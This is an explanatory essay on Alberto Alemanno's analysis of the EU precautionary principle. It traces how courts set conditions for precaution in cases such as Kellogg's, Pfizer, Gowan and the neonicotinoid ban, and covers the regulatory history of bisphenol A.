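# Alberto Alemanno on the precautionary principle and the regulation of uncertain technological risks

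## How EU courts set conditions for precaution

The precautionary principle is a rule of European Union law that lets public authorities take protective measures while the existence or extent of a risk is still scientifically uncertain. Alberto Alemanno, a professor of EU law at the business school HEC Paris, has written about it since 2001. His field is risk regulation, the law that protects health, safety and the environment, and the masthead of the European Journal of Risk Regulation (2019) lists him as Editor-in-Chief. He accepts that authorities must sometimes act before anyone has proved a danger, but he wants them to meet certain legal conditions first and courts to check that they did. He argues that most of those conditions came from judges.

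A hazard is a capacity to cause harm. The drain cleaner under a kitchen sink is hazardous because it can burn skin and eyes, whether or not anyone ever touches it. The risk is the likelihood and severity of an actual injury, so it depends on exposure. It is high in a home with a crawling baby and an unlocked cupboard, and close to nil if the bottle is in a locked garage. A toxicologist who estimates how likely a burn is, how bad it would be and what remains unknown is doing risk assessment. Parents who then choose between a child lock, a higher shelf and no drain cleaner at all are doing risk management, and two families with the same estimate may reasonably choose differently. Precaution becomes an issue if the cleaner is a new formula and the parents have to decide even though the toxicologist cannot tell whether its fumes harm a baby's lungs.

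Under EU law, experts assess risks and politically accountable authorities decide how to manage them. The European Commission's policy paper *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) divides assessment into four steps: identify the hazard, characterise it (for instance by relating dose to effect), estimate how much of it reaches people, and combine the results into a description of the risk. It places the precautionary principle in risk management, which is the authorities' task. Scientists also exercise caution, for example by building a safety factor into an acceptable daily intake, but the Commission treated that as ordinary assessment practice. The precautionary principle applies when the data are too limited for such margins to work.

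### A principle without a definition

The UN General Assembly gave the precautionary principle its first international recognition in the World Charter for Nature in 1982. Ten years later, governments at the Rio conference declared that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 made the principle a basis of European environmental policy, and it is now in Article 191(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The article names the principle but does not define it. Donati (2021) observes in *The Precautionary Principle under European Union Law* that this leaves its meaning to the decision-makers who apply it and the judges who review their decisions.

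In April 1999 the Council, made up of member states' ministers, asked the Commission for clear guidelines, and the Commission wrote its Communication in response. The Commission considered that the principle applies well beyond the environment, to human, animal and plant health. It wrote that the Communication was only general guidance and did not alter the Treaty or EU legislation, and that decision-makers and ultimately the courts would have to flesh out the principle.

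In *The Shaping of the Precautionary Principle by European Courts* (2007), Alemanno argued that the courts turned precaution from "a mere state of mind" into a general principle of Community law, the older name for EU law, and settled when, how and by whom it may be invoked. In *The Shaping of European Risk Regulation by Community Courts* (2008), he extended the argument to European risk regulation as a whole. The founding treaty did not foresee a European government of risk. Alemanno attributes its emergence to case law as well as to the large body of later health, safety and environmental legislation that the conventional account credits.

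Because precaution is now a general principle of law and not just an attitude among officials, it applies outside the environmental chapter of the Treaty, and courts can review how authorities use it. A company that loses its market to a precautionary ban can ask a court whether the authority stayed within the principle's limits.

Alemanno finds the first trace of the principle in case law in Sandoz, a 1983 case about vitamins in food. The Court of Justice let member states choose their own level of health protection as long as the science was uncertain and no common European rules existed. Donati dates the principle's use in public health from two judgments of May 1998 on BSE, or mad cow disease, in which the Court upheld emergency measures without naming the principle. These early rulings permitted authorities to act under uncertainty but contained much less about the conditions for doing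 so.

### Kellogg's

The EFTA Court in Luxembourg, which is not strictly an EU court, spelled this out. Norway answers to it as a member of the European Economic Area (EEA), which extends the single market to a few countries outside the EU. The EEA rules on free movement of goods are in substance the same as the EU's, so courts in each system draw on the other's rulings.

In April 1997 Kellogg's applied to sell corn flakes in Norway with added thiamine, riboflavin, niacin and iron. Other EEA countries already allowed the product. The Norwegian food authority refused, chiefly because the population had no nutritional need for the additives. On appeal, the health ministry argued instead that it did not matter whether these corn flakes were harmless, because equal treatment would oblige it to approve every later application too, and people might then take in more than the recommended amounts.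 Kellogg's complained to the EFTA Surveillance Authority, which polices the EEA agreement, and the Authority eventually sued.

During that dispute Norway developed a medical case, mostly about iron, which the body has a limited ability to excrete. Norway counted 20,000 people with two copies of the gene for haemochromatosis, a hereditary iron overload, and another 500,000 to 600,000 with one copy. It also considered healthy adult men and postmenopausal women to be at risk. It conceded that it could not prove that the corn flakes alone were a health hazard.

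The judges agreed with much of Norway's case. They held that each state may choose how much risk to accept, and that to invoke the principle it need only show relevant scientific uncertainty about the risk. It may also count the combined effect of all the fortified foods on the market, including future ones that it can reasonably foresee. The judges saw no sign of disguised protectionism. But the lack of a nutritional need could not by itself justify an import ban, because the question under EEA law was whether the food endangered health. An authority must first identify the potentially negative effects and then comprehensively evaluate the risk, using the most recent science. If the risk remains undetermined, and considerable harm would still be likely if those effects occurred, restrictions are lawful. The court dismissed the ministry's prediction about later applications as too hypothetical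 to meet this test, because Norway could judge each new product on its merits, in light of what else Norwegians were eating by then.

Norway lost the case on 5 April 2001 for two reasons. Its policy was inconsistent, because it refused corn flakes with 7 mg of iron per 100 g while permitting brown whey cheese with up to 10 mg. It had also made no comprehensive risk assessment by the relevant deadline, January 2000, and produced one only during the court proceedings. The judgment leaves open whether Norway could have kept the same corn flakes out if it had done the assessment first.

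### Pfizer

Seventeen months later, the Court of First Instance, now the General Court, ruled on a ban on the antibiotic virginiamycin. This ban had far more science behind it, though the official scientific advice went against it. Farmers mixed low doses of virginiamycin into feed to make animals grow faster. It is a streptogramin, a class of antibiotics that doctors use against human infections. The fear was that bacteria in livestock would become resistant, that the resistance would pass to people, and that the drugs would stop working in hospitals. Denmark banned the additive on the basis of a report by its veterinary laboratory. The laboratory acknowledged that there was no acute threat, because Danish doctors were not yet using streptogramins.

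The Commission asked its Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition for an opinion. In July 1998 the committee concluded that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark and that the Danish data did not justify a ban. It added that a full risk assessment would have to wait for quantitative evidence of how much resistance passes from livestock. Denmark then submitted a study on live rats as new evidence of transfer, but the committee replied that it contained no new information. In December 1998 the Council banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics despite this advice, and left four others on the market. Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, sued for annulment. It accused the institutions of pursuing "zero risk" and of putting political expediency before science.

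It lost on 11 September 2002. In *The Precautionary Principle*, a commentary published soon after, Segnana (2002) sets out the reasoning. An authority may not act on a "purely hypothetical" view of the risk, based on conjecture that nobody has checked scientifically. It does not need conclusive proof, because waiting for the harm to appear would defeat the purpose of the principle. But it does need a scientific assessment, as thorough as the circumstances permit, from experts who are independent, excellent and transparent. The assessment must give the authority enough information to judge whether the risk exceeds the level it considers acceptable for society.

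According to the court's press release, which Times Higher Education reprinted in *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), an authority must also consult the competent scientific committee, even where no legislation requires it, unless it can secure an equivalent scientific basis elsewhere. The judges reasoned that the authority need not follow the committee's advice, because committee members have scientific legitimacy but no democratic mandate or political responsibility. If the authority departs from the committee's opinion, however, it must give reasons of a scientific level at least equal to that of the opinion.

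The judges found that the Council had done so. It had drawn on material in the committee's own opinion, and three studies supported a link between the additive and resistance in humans. Resistance is close to irreversible, so the Council was entitled to preserve as many antibiotics as possible, including ones that doctors seldom used. The court applied a lenient standard, under which EU courts annul a complex technical decision only for a plain mistake (a "manifest error of assessment"), and it found none.

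The court enforced the consultation requirement less strictly than its own rule suggests. The committee never gave a proper opinion on the rat study, but the judges excused the omission as exceptional because the institutions already knew enough to interpret the study themselves. In Alpharma, decided the same day, they upheld the ban on a second antibiotic, bacitracin zinc, although the committee had given no opinion on that substance before the ban. They found evidence about related antibiotics sufficient. Segnana noticed the leniency and defended the result, arguing that politicians should decide which uncertain risks a society will bear.

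Nobody had proved harm in Kellogg's or Pfizer. The important difference is the grounds each authority had when it decided. Norway had a view about nutritional need and a prediction about future applications, whereas the Council had an expert opinion, the Danish data and reports from bodies such as the World Health Organization.

### The conditions and where they come from

Alemanno gave his own list of conditions in *European Court of Justice Fails to Scrutinize Precautionary Principle*, an essay for The Regulatory Review about Gowan, a later pesticide judgment. He attributed the whole list to "settled case law". The first five conditions below come from his list, and the wording of the other two comes from the Communication.

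| Condition | What it demands | Source |
|---|---|---|
| More than a purely hypothetical risk | The authority must have some scientific indication of danger, beyond conjecture. | Kellogg's and Pfizer; the Communication asks for "reasonable grounds for concern" |
| As complete a risk assessment as possible | Experts must evaluate the available evidence, and its gaps, before the authority acts. | Kellogg's, Pfizer and the Communication |
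| Non-discrimination | Comparable cases get the same treatment unless there are objective grounds for a difference. | Kellogg's and the Communication |
| Consistency | The measure must be similar in scope and nature to earlier ones in equivalent areas. | Kellogg's and the Communication |
| Examination of costs and benefits | The authority must compare the likely consequences of acting with those of doing nothing. | The Communication, as a separate condition |
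| Proportionality | The measure must suit its aim and go no further than the aim needs. | Kellogg's, Pfizer and the Communication |
| Review in the light of new science | The authority must re-examine the measure as knowledge develops. | The Communication, as a general duty |

The overlap qualifies Alemanno's thesis somewhat. The Communication appeared fourteen months before the Kellogg's judgment, and the EFTA Court's demand for proportionate, non-discriminatory, transparent and consistent measures follows its wording closely. According to the press release on Pfizer, that judgment largely reaffirmed the Commission's principles. The Commission therefore drafted much of the text, but the courts made it binding, which a policy paper could not do, and Norway lost a case over it. Alemanno's claim that judges did more than legislators still largely holds.

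The requirement to examine costs and benefits has the weakest support of the conditions Alemanno calls "settled case law". The Commission asked for a broad comparison, over the short and the long term, that includes public acceptability and gives health more weight than economic considerations. It wanted an economic cost-benefit analysis included only where appropriate and feasible. In the two judgments, the judges dealt with costs and benefits under proportionality. In Kellogg's, for example, they balanced public health against the free movement of goods. Alemanno can call the condition settled law only if proportionality already contains it. Otherwise, it rests on a Commission document that its drafters described as guidance. How much analysis a regulator must do has been disputed ever since.

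The requirement to review precautionary measures has a similar basis. The Commission tied review to advances in knowledge and set no fixed expiry date, so a ban may stand as long as the data remain inconclusive and the risk seems too high. In Kellogg's, the court came close to this when it called for policy based on the best knowledge "at any given time", and the EU's general food law of 2002 requires review of such measures for food. The Council had described the antibiotics ban as an interim measure that it could reconsider.

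The Commission also wanted precautionary measures to be able to assign responsibility for producing the missing evidence, a condition Alemanno does not list. Companies must produce it for drugs, pesticides and food additives, because EU law treats these products as dangerous until their makers show otherwise. For other products, users or public authorities may have to produce it. The Commission accepted that a particular measure could shift the burden to a producer, but refused to make that a general rule.

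Alemanno's list includes "a complete risk assessment", but the court in Pfizer accepted that a complete one may be impossible in the time available. Read literally, his wording would rule out precaution in the cases it exists for, so "as complete as possible" is the better reading. That reading is also looser and leaves judges to decide how much science is enough.

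## When regulators depart from scientific advice

The judges in Pfizer let politicians override a scientific committee, whose members have no democratic mandate, provided that the politicians gave reasons of equal scientific weight. In 2011 Alemanno and Ragnar Löfstedt, a professor of risk management at King's College London, disagreed in print about what the EU is doing when it overrides its experts. One of their examples was bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical used to make polycarbonate, a hard, clear plastic. That January the EU had banned BPA from baby bottles, although its food safety agency saw no reason to lower the safe dose.

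### Löfstedt's charge and Alemanno's correction

Löfstedt objected that the EU bans chemicals on hazard alone, without considering how much of them people are exposed to. Löfstedt (2011), in *Risk versus Hazard*, drew on 45 interviews with regulators, policymakers and industry representatives about BPA and the flame retardant deca-BDE. He found no agreement on when regulators should base decisions on hazard and when on risk. Britain leaned towards risk and Sweden towards hazard, and agencies within the same country disagreed.

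The campaign group ChemSec defends hazard-based rules in *Hazard and risk in EU chemicals legislation* (2026). It argues that science cannot define safe levels for many of the most harmful chemicals, and that companies develop safer substitutes sooner if they expect a ban. It cites the damage from leaded petrol, asbestos and DDT.

Alemanno replied that Löfstedt had misdescribed the EU's practice. He accepted that the EU had committed itself to evidence-based regulation, but thought its risk regulation has "two souls". One relies on risk assessment and on impact assessment, the study of a measure's likely costs, benefits and alternatives before it is adopted. The other responds to public demand and to what EU legislation calls "other legitimate factors". Examples in the 2002 general food law include societal, ethical and environmental considerations and the feasibility of controls.

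For Alemanno, precaution requires both a scientific assessment and a political judgement. So the EU may assess a risk properly and still decide on other grounds. This differs from banning something solely because it is hazardous.

### The ban on BPA in baby bottles

In Europe, Denmark acted first, banning BPA in food-contact plastics for children up to three in March 2010. It cited a study of newborn rats exposed to low doses. France banned BPA bottles that summer. Alemanno noted in *The Fabulous Destiny of Bisphenol A (BPA)* (2010) that, outside Europe, Canada had acted against the chemical and seven US states had restricted it.

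The Commission asked the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses risks but does not decide on measures, to examine Denmark's case. In September 2010 EFSA's panel kept its tolerable daily intake for BPA at 0.05 mg per kilogram of body weight. This is the amount a person can swallow every day for life without appreciable risk. EFSA took the dose that did no harm in a study of several generations of rats, 5 mg per kilogram, and divided it by 100 for safety. It had earlier found that babies of three to six months who drank from polycarbonate bottles took in more BPA for their weight than anyone else, but still less than the limit.

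One panel member dissented and wanted the limit treated as temporary. The panel also noted animal studies that suggested changes in the brain, effects on the immune system and greater susceptibility to breast tumours. It judged that these studies had many shortcomings and that nobody could yet assess what they meant for people.

The European Commission banned the bottles anyway on 28 January 2011, for reasons given in *Commission Directive 2011/8/EU* (2011). A baby's body is still developing and clears BPA less well than an adult's, and for months milk is its main food. Bottles were its main source of BPA, and parents could already buy bottles made of glass or other plastics. Producers had told the Commission that they were replacing the bottles voluntarily and that the cost would be limited. The Commission expressly invoked the precautionary principle and called the ban temporary, until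 further data clarified the three suspected effects.

On these facts, Alemanno's argument is stronger. EFSA had related dose to effect and estimated exposure, so it had assessed the risk. The scope of the ban also fits his account. The Commission banned BPA in baby bottles but allowed it in other food plastics, as long as no more than 0.6 mg passed into each kilogram of food. A regulator acting on hazard alone would have had no reason to limit the ban to baby bottles.

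He also considered it lawful for the Commission to set aside EFSA's conclusion, because EU legislation makes the agency's opinion one input among several. The Commission relied on gaps that EFSA itself had listed, much as the Council in Pfizer had drawn on its committee's opinion.

EU laws on GM food, health claims, medicines and food packaging require the Commission to explain any departure from an agency's opinion. Alemanno doubts that this duty is enough. He wants decisions to distinguish the evidence from other concerns.

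In the BPA directive, for example, the Commission gave its reasons in 22 paragraphs on infant health, gaps in the science and the market for bottles. It mentioned the Danish and French bans as part of the history. It did not say whether public alarm had influenced the decision, or whether it wanted a single European rule before more countries made their own. Either would be an ordinary political motive, and the second might be a good one. But a reader cannot tell whether the Commission would have imposed the ban because of the gaps in the data alone.

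### What EFSA found later

EFSA first lowered the limit in 2015, from 50 micrograms to 4. *No consumer health risk from bisphenol A exposure* reports that even the highest estimates of intake were three to five times below the new limit. EFSA made this limit temporary while it waited for a long-term rat study.

The larger change came in April 2023, when the panel set the limit at 0.2 nanograms (billionths of a gram) in EFSA's *Re-evaluation of the risks to public health*. The new limit was 20,000 times lower than the 2015 limit and 250,000 times lower than the one in force when the Commission banned the bottles. According to EFSA's *Bisphenol A in food is a health risk*, the panel had examined over 800 studies published since January 2013. It based the new limit on an increase in certain white blood cells, which it thought could lead to allergic lung inflammation and autoimmune disorders.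 People's estimated intake was now hundreds of times above the limit, although EFSA used its 2015 intake figures and acknowledged that later restrictions might have reduced intake.

The wider ban followed on 19 December 2024, in the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2024/3190* (2024). It covers plastics, can coatings, inks, adhesives and other materials that touch food. The main transition period ended on 20 July 2026, according to EU Agri-Food Platform's *EU ban on bisphenol A in food contact materials* (2026), and some uses, such as cans for fruit, vegetables and fish, have until January 2028. This time the Commission followed its experts. It based the ban on EFSA's finding and did not invoke the precautionary principle.

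One part of the new regulation does resemble what Löfstedt described, because hazard triggers a ban and the risk assessment comes afterwards. It prohibits other bisphenols once the EU has classified them as hazardous in certain ways, for instance as toxic to reproduction. A company can still get permission for a specific use, but only after EFSA has assessed it.

The Commission had named immune effects as an open question, and EFSA later based its new limit on them. This supports the 2011 decision in one respect, by showing that the uncertainty was more than a pretext. It does not prove that the decision was right, because the 800 studies came out after the ban and the Commission should be judged on what it could know when it acted. The ban would have been just as lawful if the studies had cleared BPA. If EFSA's new limit is correct, the 2011 measure was far too narrow, because it left BPA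 in everyone else's food packaging.

The new limit is also in dispute. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) rejects it in *Bisphenol A in everyday products* and proposes one a thousand times higher. BfR objects that the healthy mice in the studies did not fall ill from the extra cells, and that nobody has looked for the effect in another species. The mice in the key study lived in polycarbonate cages, so their true dose is unclear. EFSA converted mouse doses into human ones using measurements from one or two animals over a single hour, and BfR thinks this alone made the limit 10 to 100 times too low. The European Medicines Agency makes essentially the same criticisms.

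| Assessment | Tolerable daily intake (nanograms per kg of body weight) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| EFSA, in force in 2011 | 50,000 | Dose that did no harm in rats, divided by 100 |
| EFSA, 2015 (temporary) | 4,000 | New data, with an allowance for uncertain effects |
| EFSA, 2023 | 0.2 | Immune cells in mice |
| BfR | 200 | Reduced sperm count in adult rats |

EFSA has strong support among academic researchers. In *The Conflict between Regulatory Agencies*, vom Saal, Antoniou and colleagues (2024) argue that earlier assessments relied on industry-funded studies that followed official test guidelines, while regulators dismissed thousands of academic findings. They think those guidelines suit poisons but can miss chemicals that interfere with hormones at low doses.

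### Precaution and cost-benefit analysis

Critics of precaution also object that it leads to bad choices even when everyone agrees on the science. They usually prefer cost-benefit analysis, which weighs a measure's total expected costs against its total expected benefits. In *What Price Safety?* (2002), Giandomenico Majone, a political scientist at the European University Institute, made the case in detail, starting with opportunity cost. He argued that resources spent on small, poorly understood risks are not available for large, familiar ones, and that a regulator who responds to one alarm after another will end up with distorted priorities.

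Majone then used an example from decision theory. Suppose that option A causes ten deaths if a chemical proves toxic and none otherwise, while option B causes one death either way. A regulator who looks only at the worst case always chooses B. The standard rule is to multiply each loss by its probability and add up the results. If *p* is the probability that the chemical is toxic, A has an expected loss of 10*p* deaths and B of 1, so A is better whenever *p* is below one in ten. Majone then replaced the ten deaths with 1.1. A regulator following the worst-case rule still chooses B, although A is now better unless toxicity is more than about 91% likely. He thought that precaution pushes regulators towards the worst-case rule. He made an exception for threats of serious and irreversible damage, where losses may have no upper bound and an expected value cannot be calculated.

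Defenders of precaution answer that the probabilities are often unknown. Majone replied that complete ignorance amounts to treating all outcomes as equally likely, which supplies the probabilities. This is the weakest step in his argument, because the result depends on how one lists the outcomes. If the possible outcomes of BPA are listed as harm and no harm, the chance of harm is one half. If they are listed as brain effects, immune effects, tumours and no harm, it rises to three quarters without any new evidence. He is more convincing when he says that regulators are almost never completely ignorant and should use whatever they know, weighted by its reliability.

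Precaution also gives little guidance on how far to go. Majone observed that a cautious toxicologist can always pick a more sensitive species, then a more sensitive strain, and has no obvious place to stop short of zero exposure. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that every option, including doing nothing, carries risks, so a principle that forbids risky steps forbids all of them.

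Sunstein's point applies to baby bottles, because bottles made without BPA have to be made from something else. All the Commission said about the substitutes in 2011 was that they were on the market and had to meet strict safety rules. In 2024 it withdrew its approval of bisphenol S, a chemical relative of BPA, for use in food plastics, after the EU had classified bisphenol S as toxic to reproduction. Vom Saal and colleagues call such replacements "regrettable substitutions".

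The usual reply to the critics is that cost-benefit analysis is too utilitarian. It adds up gains and losses without regard to who bears them, so a small saving for millions of shoppers can outweigh a serious injury to a few infants. Someone who believes infants have a special claim to protection will reject that conclusion even if every probability used to reach it is right.

In *A few comments on the Precautionary Principle*, the slides for a 2013 talk in Tokyo, Alemanno labelled the critique of the principle "PP < CBA" and the defence "PP > CBA". He gave his own position as "PP // CBA", using the sign for parallel lines, but did not explain it on the slides. He seems to have meant that precaution determines whether an authority may act before it has proof, and cost-benefit analysis helps it choose what to do. This reading best fits his list of conditions, which includes an examination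 of costs and benefits.

The 2024 regulation shows that a regulator can weigh trade-offs within a strict ban. The Commission still allows BPA in filters that remove bacteria, viruses and heavy metals from food, because no workable substitute exists. It also exempted the coatings of very large tanks, which owners would otherwise have had to scrap at disproportionate cost. Neither exemption required a precise probability of harm. Majone himself noted that scientists can often rank risks that they cannot quantify. A ranking would have been enough to compare polycarbonate bottles with the alternatives in 2011.

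Deciding what else to include in the comparison is harder. The Commission's 2000 Communication lets authorities consider public acceptability, and Majone complained that "an adjustable peg can justify any measure." Alemanno's remedy is to make authorities show how much weight they gave public acceptability.

### What transparency can settle

In Tokyo, Alemanno also asked for more transparency about "science policies", the assumptions that assessors have to choose when data do not settle a question. Majone's account of dose and effect contains a standard example. Animal tests use high doses, and the same results can fit either a curve with a safe threshold or a straight line on which every dose does some harm, so assessors have to choose whether to assume that a safe level exists.

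Openness did not resolve the dispute between EFSA and BfR over BPA, but it made the reasons for it clear. EFSA published its method in 2017, before it reviewed the studies, and later invited public comment on its draft opinion. The two bodies then published a joint paper on their remaining differences. The thousandfold gap comes mainly from which effect each body chose, how it converted mouse doses into human ones and how it handled the remaining uncertainty.

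The gap matters for proportionality, because a limit on how much BPA may pass into food would be milder than a ban. One of the Commission's reasons for a ban was that no reliable test could enforce a limit derived from EFSA's figure. A rough calculation supports this, using the conventional assumption in EU packaging rules that a 60 kg adult eats a kilogram of packaged food a day. EFSA's figure then allows 12 nanograms of BPA per kilogram of food, whereas the test methods in the regulation need only detect 1,000. BfR's figure would allow 12,000, which such tests could detect. The Commission did not mention BfR's figure in its recitals, so a maker of cans cannot tell whether the Commission rejected it on scientific grounds or preferred the more protective of two defensible limits.

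## What courts should check, and what they have checked

If a manufacturer challenged a BPA measure in court, the judges would look for a manifest error of assessment, meaning a plain mistake, rather than decide whether EFSA or BfR had the better science. In *Bayer CropScience v Commission* (2018), a case on insecticides that harm bees, the General Court of the European Union explained that judges check whether the authority followed the procedural rules, stated the facts accurately and did not misuse its powers. To prove a manifest error, a challenger needs evidence that makes the authority's view of the facts implausible, not just evidence for an equally good rival view.

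Because judges defer so much on substance, they attach more importance to procedure. An authority with wide discretion must examine all the relevant evidence carefully and impartially, and give adequate reasons. The General Court counts the thorough scientific assessment required in *Pfizer* among these procedural guarantees.

Alemanno thinks judges have neglected procedural checks that they themselves announced, though he does not ask them to redo the toxicology. His main example is Gowan, a case about the fungicide fenarimol.

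### Gowan

The facts come from the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Gowan Comércio Internacional e Serviços Lda v Ministero della Salute* (2010). A pesticide's active substance needed EU approval, and one member state assessed it on behalf of the rest. The United Kingdom assessed fenarimol and recommended approval in 1996, subject to some further information. To find out whether fenarimol disrupts hormones, the Commission asked in 2000 for a study of fish over their whole life cycle. Gowan, the Portuguese company that had taken over the application, supplied one. The UK concluded that the long-term risk to fish was acceptable, and in January 2004 a working group of the member states' standing committee validated the study and the wider assessment.

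That October the Commission circulated a paper recommending approval for ten years. According to the Italian court that later referred the case, it contained no restrictions. Several member states objected because of the hormone question, and in August 2005 the Commission told Gowan that it might refuse approval altogether. Gowan offered to give up some uses, but early in 2006 the Commission proposed approval for seven years, with fewer uses than Gowan had offered to accept. The standing committee could not agree on an opinion, so the Commission cut the period to 18 months. The final directive, of December 2006, allowed fenarimol on tomatoes, aubergines, melons, ornamental plants, and peppers and cucumbers in greenhouses. It left out vines, apples, pears, peaches and strawberries, which had been among Gowan's main markets.

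To comply with the directive, Italy withdrew its authorisations, and Gowan sued in Rome. The Italian court asked the Court of Justice whether the directive was valid given that the scientific assessment had been favourable. The Court upheld the directive on 22 December 2010, in Case C-77/09.

The Court found no manifest error, because the UK's assessment did not bind the Commission, which could choose stricter measures. The Commission also had not contradicted the assessment, since it had approved fenarimol.

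On precaution, the Court restated the test from earlier rulings and held that the worries about hormones were not purely hypothetical. It cited evidence some member states had submitted to the standing committee, studies the Commission mentioned in its written observations, and a 1999 Commission strategy on hormone disrupters. It added that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had not yet finished its guidelines for testing such effects.

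On proportionality, the Court said it would intervene only if the restrictions were "manifestly inappropriate". Gowan could still seek renewal after the 18 months, and approval for other crops after a full assessment.

### Alemanno's objection

Alemanno published a long case note on the judgment, *Case C-79/09, Gowan Comércio Internacional e Serviços Lda v. Ministero della Salute* (2011), whose title misprints the case number. In his shorter essay for The Regulatory Review, he wrote that the Court "paid lip service" to the conditions for precaution. In his account, it took a cursory look at a mix of evidence that policymakers, rather than risk assessors, had gathered, and never asked whether the Commission had taken the proper steps.

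The judgment supports him on this. The Court closely examined only one condition on his list, whether the concern was more than hypothetical. It did not describe the member states' evidence or ask whether the UK's assessors had seen it. It described the other material as concerning hormone disrupters in general. It also did not apply the Pfizer rule on departing from scientific advice.

The file contained stronger evidence, which was advice from the EU's Scientific Committee on Plants that fenarimol's effect on the fertility of male rats was relevant to people. The Court mentioned this advice in its account of the facts but made no use of it. A stricter court might therefore have upheld the restrictions too, by relying on that advice.

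The court might also have asked about the timetable, which requires no knowledge of toxicology. The Commission justified the 18-month approval by saying that a short period guaranteed an early reassessment. But it gave Gowan two years from the completion of the OECD guidelines to submit new hormone studies. The OECD had not finished the guidelines by December 2006, so the studies could not fall due before December 2008, and the approval expired in June 2008. It is hard to see what new evidence on hormones the early reassessment was supposed to use.

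Alemanno wants courts to review the scientific process that precedes a decision and how the decision relates to it. Much of this is ordinary judicial work. A court can find out whether experts assessed the substance before the authority decided, whether they saw the evidence that the authority later relied on, and whether anyone compared the measure with the alternatives. But a court that asks whether the authority's reasons match the experts' in scientific quality has to form some view of the science.

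The best defence of the Court is that the company seeking approval bears the burden of proof, so doubts count against the company. Alemanno's essay does not discuss this. But the burden of proof explains only part of the result, because the Commission had accepted in the directive itself that fenarimol, with suitable safeguards, could be expected to meet the approval criteria for the uses examined.

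### The ban on three neonicotinoids

Neonicotinoids are insecticides that farmers often apply to seeds before sowing. In 2008 a German seed company left out the adhesive that makes the neonicotinoid clothianidin stick to maize seed. Alemanno (2013) reports in *The Science, Law and Policy of Neonicotinoids and Bees* that wind carried clothianidin dust onto flowering oilseed rape, where it killed 11,500 bee colonies.

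Early in 2012, three studies suggested that doses too low to kill bees outright could still harm them. One team fitted honeybees with radio tags and found that many of those exposed to thiamethoxam did not return to the hive. Another found that bumblebee colonies exposed to imidacloprid grew more slowly and produced fewer queens. A third found that honeybees exposed to imidacloprid or clothianidin foraged less. EFSA replied that most of the doses were probably higher than bees encounter in the field and that more research was needed.

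The Commission asked EFSA to reassess all three substances by the end of the year. In January 2013 EFSA identified high acute risks to honeybees from drifting dust, from residues in nectar and pollen, and from the droplets of sap that young maize plants exude, though not every risk applied to every substance and crop. It lacked the data to finish assessing several other kinds of exposure. In May the Commission banned most uses on around 100 crops, including maize, oilseed rape and sunflowers, with exceptions for greenhouses and for spraying after flowering.

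Alemanno thought the ban was clearly precautionary, although the Commission did not expressly invoke the principle, and he called it "doubtful" that the ban met the conditions. One of his reasons was that EFSA had used draft guidelines that nobody had validated. EU pesticide law requires the risk to bees to be assessed using EU or internationally agreed test guidelines.

Bayer and Syngenta, the manufacturers, made a similar argument in court. In May 2018 the General Court accepted part of Alemanno's legal premise, agreeing that EFSA could not treat the draft as binding before the member states had approved it. But it rejected his account of the facts, finding that EFSA had not treated the draft as binding. EFSA had relied on its own scientific opinion of May 2012, which surveyed the published research and pointed out gaps in the older test methods. Footnotes in the thiamethoxam assessment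 did mention the draft, but the judges concluded that these referred only to existing data or to how EFSA presented its results. They declined to decide whether the term "test guidelines" in the law covers such documents.

This left EFSA with no agreed and up-to-date criteria for what counts as safe for bees, as the former head of its pesticides unit told a UK parliamentary committee. EFSA worked mainly from laboratory tests, because proper field tests had to wait for new guidance. The General Court acknowledged that EFSA may therefore have been unable to rule out some risks that did not exist. Waiting for the guidance and then for field tests would have taken at least four years, or two and a half to three if the companies had started from the draft guidance. The judges held that the Commission could prefer a quick answer to a fuller one.

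That is a reasonable use of precaution, but it weakens the requirement that an assessment be as complete as possible, because completeness now depends partly on a deadline that the Commission sets and that judges also review leniently. A regulator that wanted uncertainty could create it by giving its scientists too little time. Nothing suggests this happened here. The law normally gives EFSA three months for such a review, and EFSA had about eight.

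Bayer and Syngenta were better placed than Gowan in one respect, because their products already had approval and the Commission had to prove that the products no longer met the criteria. The General Court made this fairly easy by requiring only solid evidence that raised reasonable doubts. It also helped the Commission that the EU had tightened its rules on bees since the original approvals.

Bayer lost its appeal at the Court of Justice of the European Union on 6 May 2021 (*Case C‑499/18 P*, 2021). The campaign group Pesticide Action Network Europe, which had intervened on the Commission's side, welcomed the ruling in *European Court of Justice confirms 2013 restrictions on neonics* (2021). It reported that the Court also confirmed that the Commission could use EFSA's recent findings before the member states had validated them. If that account is right, little remains of Alemanno's objection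 to the method.

EFSA has since repeated the assessment with its finished guidance and newer evidence, and its *Neonicotinoids* reports that the risks to bees were real. This supports the ban, but it cannot show that the 2013 assessment was good enough when the Commission relied on it.

### How much study of costs is enough

Alemanno also measured the ban against the Commission's 2000 Communication and impact assessment guidelines. The first comprehensive economic study he cited, which Bayer and Syngenta funded, came from the Humboldt Forum for Food and Agriculture. It valued neonicotinoid seed treatment at more than €4 billion a year to European growers, compared with using no pesticides. Alemanno noted other research suggesting that the treatment may do little for yields.

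The companies told the General Court that the Commission had made no impact assessment. The judges answered that the Communication does not prescribe a format or require a written report. Precise figures are usually impossible, because an authority that knew all the consequences would not need precaution. The authority only has to inform itself about the likely effects of acting and of not acting, economic and otherwise, and take them into account.

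The proof that the Commission had done so was slight, consisting largely of an annex to an internal note to the responsible Commissioner, dated 21 January 2013. The annex summarised the Humboldt study and mentioned both a report for the European Parliament recommending a total ban and the campaign groups that wanted one. The note acknowledged that the Commission had no complete overview of the alternative products, which member states authorise individually.

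The judges also gave weight to the experience of Germany, France, Italy and Slovenia, which had suspended some uses for several years and reported no damage to farming or the environment. Syngenta objected that "if one does not look one will not find". The General Court replied that the Commission had met the member states repeatedly while preparing the ban and could rely on their silence. I think many economists would side with Syngenta, because a ministry that has not measured yields cannot report whether they fell.

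On the same day, the General Court reached a very different outcome in a parallel case about fipronil, a BASF insecticide that the Commission had restricted in August 2013. The court annulled most of the restrictions, as it announced in *The General Court confirms the validity of the restrictions* (2018). It held that the Commission had breached the precautionary principle by not comparing the consequences of acting with those of doing nothing. The ban on treated seeds remained in place only because BASF did not sell such seeds itself and so had no right to contest it.

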